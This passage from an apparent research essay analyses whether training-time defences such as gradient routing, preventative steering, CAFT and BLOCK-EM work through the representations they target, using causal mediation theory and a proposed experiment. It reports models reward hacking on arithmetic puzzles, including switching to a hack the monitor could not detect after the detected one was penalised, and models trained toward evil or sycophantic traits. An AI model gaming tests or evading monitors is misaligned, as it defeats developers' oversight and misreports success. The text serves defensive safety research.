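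Qwen3-8B was trained on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways. The monitor detected only one of these, which was to replace the test with a trivial one. Penalising flagged responses eliminated that hack, but the model learned to remove a constraint from the test instead, and did so in about 26% of responses. With routing, up to 38% of responses contained the trivial-test hack before the deletion, and almost none contained any hack afterwards. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

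Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and their puzzle scores were lower. When only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as routing.

A control run used the same two adapters but updated both on every response. Deleting one of them left hacking at about 22%, so routing was responsible for much of the improvement. The finished routed model is the same before and after deletion except for the deleted adapter, so the hacks present before deletion must have depended on that adapter. This comparison doesn't show why the rest of the model failed to learn them.

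Ward and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that a model already rewarded for detected hacks is under less training pressure to discover others. The second is that the deleted adapter may have made undetected hacks likely already, leaving the retained adapter less to learn, much as in preventative steering. The third is that the deleted adapter may have absorbed the updates. Shilov and colleagues had found evidence for absorption when unlabelled Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the others. Ward and colleagues found no strong difference of this kind in exploratory runs.

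Another of their results is hard to explain by confinement alone. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts, half of which contained hacks, and then explicitly asked it to hack. The routed model never did, while the model before fine-tuning and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. If routing had only kept the new hacks out of the retained adapter, the rate should have stayed near 30%. Perhaps the retained adapter learned to offset the other one, as weights can offset a steering vector. But the experiment used only one training run per method, so the difference may just be variation between runs.

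### The variable has to be known

The most general objection to evidence from swaps is that a loose enough definition of "carrying a variable" makes the claim empty. Geiger and colleagues state in their work on distributed alignment search that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to an alignment. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) let the alignment be any sufficiently complex non-linear function of the activations, and found that such alignments fitted the algorithm almost perfectly in every network tested, including networks that couldn't do the task. Roughly, a flexible alignment can decode the input, compute the required answer itself and return an activation that the network already turns into that answer.

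IIT largely avoids this problem when the developer fixes the neurons before training, because the alignment then can't be adjusted to fit the results. The problem partly returns if the developer tries several alignments and reports the best. In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues found that aligning layers near the output was ineffective, and that each group of neurons had to sit directly above its own part of the image. Shih and colleagues used a linear subspace, chose the layer using separate data and tested the edit on new examples. Models that couldn't do the task also failed their test, whereas such models would pass a test with an unlimited alignment.

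A more practical limit is that the developer must know how the variable should affect the output. For a partial sum, arithmetic gives the right output after any swap. For the language of an answer, a translator could supply the right output, since swapping "English" for "Spanish" should leave the content unchanged. Nobody has a comparable rule for evil or sycophancy. If an experimenter copied a value for "evil" from one conversation into another, many replies would count as correct, and someone would have to decide how the trait should affect each reply before training on it.

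Gradient routing avoids that requirement, but it guarantees less about what the reserved weights hold. They learn whatever helps on the flagged examples, which can include ordinary skill at the task. In Ward and colleagues' method, they also learn from unflagged responses. The researchers suggest that deleting useful features along with the hacks may be one reason their models sometimes did worse on the intended task than models trained with a simple penalty.

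## What would a causal justification require?

The swap tests work for a partial sum but not for traits such as evil. A developer can still ask whether an intervention changed behaviour through the representation it is named after. Statisticians study the same problem in medicine, where a drug may work directly or through another of its effects, and most of their definitions apply to training runs.

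### What repeated runs establish

Let A be the intervention, with A = 1 for a run that uses it and A = 0 for a run that doesn't. M is the path that the supposed mediator takes through training, such as the activation along an evil vector after each update. Training ends with weights θ, and Y is the finished model's behaviour on a fixed set of test prompts, such as its average evil score. Chance also plays a part, through the starting values of the adapter and the order of the examples, and a random seed u fixes both. If Y(a, u) is the behaviour after a run with intervention a and seed u, the total effect of A is the average over seeds of

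Y(1, u) − Y(0, u)

The developer decides which runs get the intervention, so nothing else makes the two groups differ systematically. Suppose three seeds give evil scores of 92, 88 and 90 without a defence and 30, 36 and 33 with it. The differences are −62, −52 and −57, so the estimated effect is −57, with a 95% confidence interval from about −69 to −45.

A single training run can mislead when effects are smaller. Gupta and Gupta used reinforcement learning to train one model with a prompt that emphasised the evidence. The trained model followed the document 3.6 percentage points more often than the original model (p = 0.007), but across four seeds the average gain was 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.8 to +4.1. The p-value accounted for variation between questions but not between runs.

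Researchers also need to define Y carefully. If they score only the answers that pass a filter, such as a coherence check, the intervention can change which answers pass. Gupta and Gupta found that a problem of this kind changed one of their estimates by a factor of four, so they fixed the set of questions before intervening.

With these precautions, held-out behaviour is causal evidence, but only about A, and only for the tested prompts, model, data and training recipe. In preventative steering, A includes the vector's direction, length and layer, and everything the vector disturbs. Comparing the evil vector with a random one of the same length shows that the direction matters to A's effect, but not that the effect passed through M.

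The gap between A and M is narrower for concept ablation and BLOCK-EM, because both try to hold the mediator fixed. If such an edit changed only M, its total effect would be the effect of holding M fixed. The case for these methods therefore depends heavily on how little they change besides M.

### The effect that passes through a mediator

The standard definitions come from Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001. His main example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Pearl finds the effect that passes through aspirin by imagining that each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. He finds the direct effect by imagining that each patient gets the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it.

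For training, let Y(a, M(a′)) be the behaviour after a run that uses intervention a while the mediator follows the path it would have taken under a′. Averaged over seeds, the effects are:

- total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- mediated effect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The mediated effect is the change in behaviour when only the mediator responds to the intervention. Expressing it as a percentage of the total effect can mislead, because the mediated and direct shares often don't add up to 100%. Suppose the evil score is 90 × M × D, where M is the strength of an evil representation and D is how much the model learns from the data in general. Both are 1 without a defence, and the defence halves both, so the score falls from 90 to 22.5, a total effect of −67.5. Halving M alone gives 45, so the mediated effect is −45, or 67% of the total. The direct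 effect, from halving D alone, is also −45, so the two shares add up to 133%.

The share also depends on the starting point. Restoring M in the defended model raises the score from 22.5 to 45, which suggests that M accounts for only 33% of the total effect. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the mediated effect measured from one starting point plus the direct effect measured from the other, here −45 and −22.5. In a linear system, the starting point makes no difference and the mediated and direct shares add up to 100%.

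A researcher can also hold M at one fixed level in both conditions, which gives what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. Grant and colleagues came close to this when they deleted the gradient component along the evil vector, which left about 70% of steering's protection in place. This doesn't show that the other 30% passes through that component. Pearl points out that holding variables fixed can't isolate an indirect effect, because the direct path stays open. Deletion also sets the component to zero, which isn't its natural value in either condition, since it is positive on average without steering and negative with it.

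In a trained language model, researchers can measure these effects almost exactly as Pearl defines them. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it takes with "man".

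A medical researcher can't do the equivalent with a patient, because finding out how much aspirin the patient would take on the drug means giving them the drug. But a model with fixed weights can process the same sentence under any combination of settings. Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is far from linear.

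### Why training makes this harder

Training falls between the cases of the patient and the fixed model. A developer can train twice from the same seed, with and without the intervention, and record the mediator each time. Both M(0) and M(1) are therefore observable, apart from small numerical differences between runs, but it is hard to make the mediator in one run follow the path it took in the other.

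At each training step, the mediator (the activation along a direction) depends on the current weights and helps determine the next update, which then changes the activation. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Time-varying Mediators and Exposures* (Zheng and van der Laan, 2017) studies the medical version of this problem, in which the treatment and mediator at each point depend on their past values and affect their future ones.

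Suppose steering slows all learning during the first 50 updates. Slower learning limits the growth of the evil representation and also makes the finished model less evil in other ways. If a researcher then forces the evil representation to follow the path it would have taken without steering, it isn't clear whether the speed of learning should also be what it would have been without steering. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes a case in which this ambiguity prevents the natural direct effect from being defined, because the effect could start either before or after an intermediate variable.

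One statistical workaround, used in *Does weight mediate the effect of smoking on coronary heart disease?*, is to draw the mediator at random from its distribution among smokers or non-smokers, instead of asking what a particular person would have weighed. The mediational g-formula in *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) can allow for confounders that change over time. Such methods need data on many individuals. A developer can record everything about a training run but may have only five runs and millions of trainable weights, so changing the mediator directly is more promising than estimating its effect statistically.

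The same value of the mediator M may also have a different effect at the end of training than at the beginning. The direction that Gupta and Gupta tracked hardly turned during training, but later layers can become less sensitive to a direction even when it stays fixed, as Bhalla and colleagues' refusal vector suggests.

Finally, activations from one run may be meaningless in another. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂. One run ends with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, and another with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. Both networks output x, but copying the middle value from the first into the second makes the second output 2x × 2 = 4x. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same model are probably more compatible. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied whole layer-20 activations from the original Llama model into a fine-tuned one, its answers stayed coherent.

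### What the evidence would have to include

These definitions and difficulties suggest seven requirements for claiming that a training-time intervention works through a particular representation.

1. The researcher fixes the mediator before training. Two finished models differ along a great many directions, and someone who searches afterwards will find one that fits the result.
2. The edit changes the mediator and little else. It should also be no larger than changes that occur naturally, since Shih and colleagues found steering vectors that worked only at many times the natural size.
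3. Controls match the edit in how much they disturb the model, and not merely in length or in number of directions.
4. An experiment blocks or replaces the mediator's response while the weights are still learning. Editing the finished model comes too late, because the mediator may already have shaped everything else the model learned.
5. The mediator keeps its meaning. Repeating the original steering test at several checkpoints would show this better than checking that the direction hasn't turned.
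6. Researchers look for other routes to the same behaviour, including with longer training and in other contexts.
7. The account predicts results on new data, and the researcher records the prediction before training. An explanation that can accommodate any outcome gives no reason to expect the next one.

Blocking a path during training has a precedent in much smaller models. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen activations at set values throughout training, a technique they call clamping. Their two-layer transformers learned to label an image by finding the matching image earlier in the sequence and copying its label. Several of the eight attention heads in the second layer learned to do this.

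With every other second-layer head switched off, the strongest head still gave 98% accuracy. Removing it after training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the other heads could make up for its loss, so the small drop did not show that the head was unimportant. Singh and colleagues then trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head active, trying each of the eight in turn. Every version learned the task, though somewhat later than the full network.

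Given this result, a model that still learns the trait when researchers block M may ordinarily learn it through M and use another route only because of the block. If blocking M prevents the trait without damaging learning in general, the model needed M to learn the trait under those conditions.

The table shows which requirements have been met for each of the four main methods. "Met" means that researchers did the required work, even if the result was unfavourable.

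| Requirement | ReFT | CAFT | Preventative steering | BLOCK-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator fixed in advance | Untested | Met | Met | Met |
| Edit changes little else | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Matched controls | Untested | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Path blocked during training | Untested | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Stable meaning | Met | Untested | Partly met | Partly met |
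| Search for other routes | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Met |
| Forecast on new data | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Partly met |

ReFT is untested in most rows because it learns its subspace during training, so no mediator is specified beforehand. It does well on stable meaning because the original weights never change. These marks don't reflect how well ReFT learns a task, which is all it was designed to do.

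The marks for CAFT rest largely on experiments by Nadaf and by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues. Nadaf's random subspaces count as only partly matched controls because they carried too little of the activation. BLOCK-EM has the best controls because Ustaomeroglu and Qu also penalised the latents that fine-tuning had moved the most. After misalignment returned in longer training, they also searched thoroughly for other routes. The forecasts for preventative steering are the most specific, but the gradient measurements behind them were accurate for evil and sycophancy and inaccurate for hallucination.

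No method fully meets the requirements for a clean edit and a blocked path, which are the most useful for separating an effect through M from A's other effects. CAFT and BLOCK-EM hold their mediators fixed during training, but later layers can rebuild a direction that CAFT has removed, and BLOCK-EM's penalty applies only to the training responses. For preventative steering, the deletion experiment set the gradient component to zero instead of to its value in training without the defense.

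### An experiment on preventative steering

A fairly small experiment could improve on that deletion test. It would use Grant and colleagues' set-up, which trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil responses written in capitals and adds the evil vector after the 20th of 28 blocks. The mediator would be the training signal along the evil vector at that point. All runs would freeze the last eight blocks, so everything the model learns would depend on the gradient at the output of block 20.

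At each step, the researcher runs the same batch through the same weights twice, once with the vector and once without. The vector enters after block 20, so the first 20 blocks compute identical activations in both passes and only the gradients that come back to them differ. Let g¹ be the gradient at one token with the vector, g⁰ the gradient without it, and d the evil vector scaled to length one. The researcher then trains on a mixed gradient:

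g = (gᵐ·d)d + [gᵃ − (gᵃ·d)d]

The superscript m selects the pass that supplies the component along the evil vector, and a selects the pass that supplies the rest. Setting both to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting both to 1 gives preventative steering. The two new arms mix the passes. With a = 1 and m = 0, the component along the evil vector comes from the ordinary pass and the rest comes from the steered pass. With a = 0 and m = 1, the sources are swapped.

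Freezing the last eight blocks also tests the cue explanation, because only those blocks receive the vector. If steering protects only by acting as a cue, freezing those blocks should remove the protection. If the protection remains, the mixed arms can show which part of the gradient is responsible.

| Account of the protection | Evil score with steering's gradient and the ordinary signal along the vector | Evil score with the ordinary gradient and steering's signal along the vector |
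|---|---|---|
| It passes through the signal along the vector | High | Low |
| It passes through the rest of the gradient | Low | High |
| Either part is enough | Low | Low |
| Both parts are needed | High | High |

Intermediate scores are more likely than any of these pure cases. Deleting the component made steering less protective, so restoring the ordinary signal, which usually pushes towards evil, may weaken the protection further. That is only a guess, because Grant and colleagues deleted the component in all 28 blocks and trained all of them.

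Two more arms would serve as controls by making the same swaps along a different direction. That direction would be at right angles to the evil vector but account for as much of the change that steering makes to the gradient as the evil vector does. The researcher can measure both shares before training. This would be a better control than a random direction, since steering hardly changes the gradient along most random directions.

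The capitals habit shows whether a swap is selective. If steering's signal along the vector alone lowers the evil score and the model still learns capitals, that signal is the selective part of the method, and the loss of capitals under strong steering probably comes from the rest of the gradient. If the evil score and the capitals habit both fall, the swap may just be slowing all learning.

One epoch on this dataset takes 147 updates. Six arms with five seeds each require 30 short runs, though each update takes about twice as much compute as usual. The researcher should write down the predictions first, then score every answer to prompts not used to build the vector, under several system prompts.

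A follow-up on the finished models could test the next causal step, from the activation along the evil vector to behaviour. As the steered model writes each token, the researcher replaces its coordinate along d after block 20 with the value the undefended model computes for the same text. If the steered model then becomes more evil, at least part of the protection passes through that coordinate. The last eight blocks are frozen and identical in both models, so they respond to a given activation in the same way. This avoids the problem in the two-weight network.

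The mixed arms only approximate Pearl's natural effect. Each arm computes both gradients from its own current weights, so the "ordinary" signal in a steered run isn't the signal the undefended run would have had at that step. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* describes an approach closer to this design, in which researchers split a treatment into components that affect the outcome through different pathways. Replaying signals recorded in another run would be closer to Pearl's definition, but a recorded signal doesn't fade when the weights have compensated, and it could drive the activations out of range, as forcing the gradient's sign did.

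Training in the mixed arms might also never converge, because a mixed gradient generally isn't the gradient of any single loss. A pilot run should check that the models in these arms stay coherent, and that the undefended model still becomes evil with the last eight blocks frozen. Even a clear result would cover only one trait, one layer and one model.

### Are total effects enough?

Many developers have little use for a causal justification. A company that fine-tunes similar models on similar data every month needs them to behave well, and it can measure how much a defence helps by repeating runs. Pearl similarly argues that the total effect is the right measure of how much a drug benefits a population with its existing aspirin habits. A mediation study may reach the wrong answer, and it uses compute that could go towards more seeds and more varied test prompts.

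The reason to study an intervention's mechanism is that the intervention may be used in conditions that differ from the test. Pearl borrows an example from Hesslow about a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots) directly but also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. Suppose the pill directly causes 3 extra cases per 10,000 women, and pregnancy causes 10 extra cases per 10,000 pregnancies. If half of the women would otherwise become pregnant, the pill prevents 5 cases per 10,000 women and causes 3, a total effect of −2. If only a tenth would, it prevents 1 and causes 3, a total effect of +2. A trial in the first population would therefore give the wrong sign for the second, although the direct effect is 3 in both.

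The total effects of training interventions also change with the setting. Preventative steering, for example, lowered the evil score more under a new system prompt than under the one used in training. That change helped the developer, but a developer who knows only the total effect can't predict whether it will be stronger or weaker in the next setting.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model passes all 3,000 independent test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service handling 10 million requests a day would fail 10,000 times daily. The limit holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of real use, which they can't be for situations that haven't arisen yet.

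Defenders of total effects can reply that a known mechanism gives no such limit either. Knowing the pill's direct effect helps because the biology stays the same across populations, but nobody has shown that a model's internal mechanisms are as stable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose their latents by causal tests, and misalignment still returned after more training on the same data. A developer who relied on the mechanism would have been more confident than one who retested the model.

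A mechanism can still be useful without guaranteeing anything, because developers can use it to decide where to test. If a defence works partly by tying the trait to its training context, the developer should look for failures in contexts that the model represents in a similar way. Kwon and colleagues' similarity measure helped to find such contexts after inoculation prompting, which random prompts might have missed for a long time.

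Evidence of total effects seems sufficient when real use resembles the tests, failures are visible and reversible, and the developer retests after every change to the model or the data. It is not enough to support a claim that a defence will hold in untested situations. A mediation result can support that claim only to the extent that researchers have checked that the mediator works the same way in other contexts, after further training and in other models.
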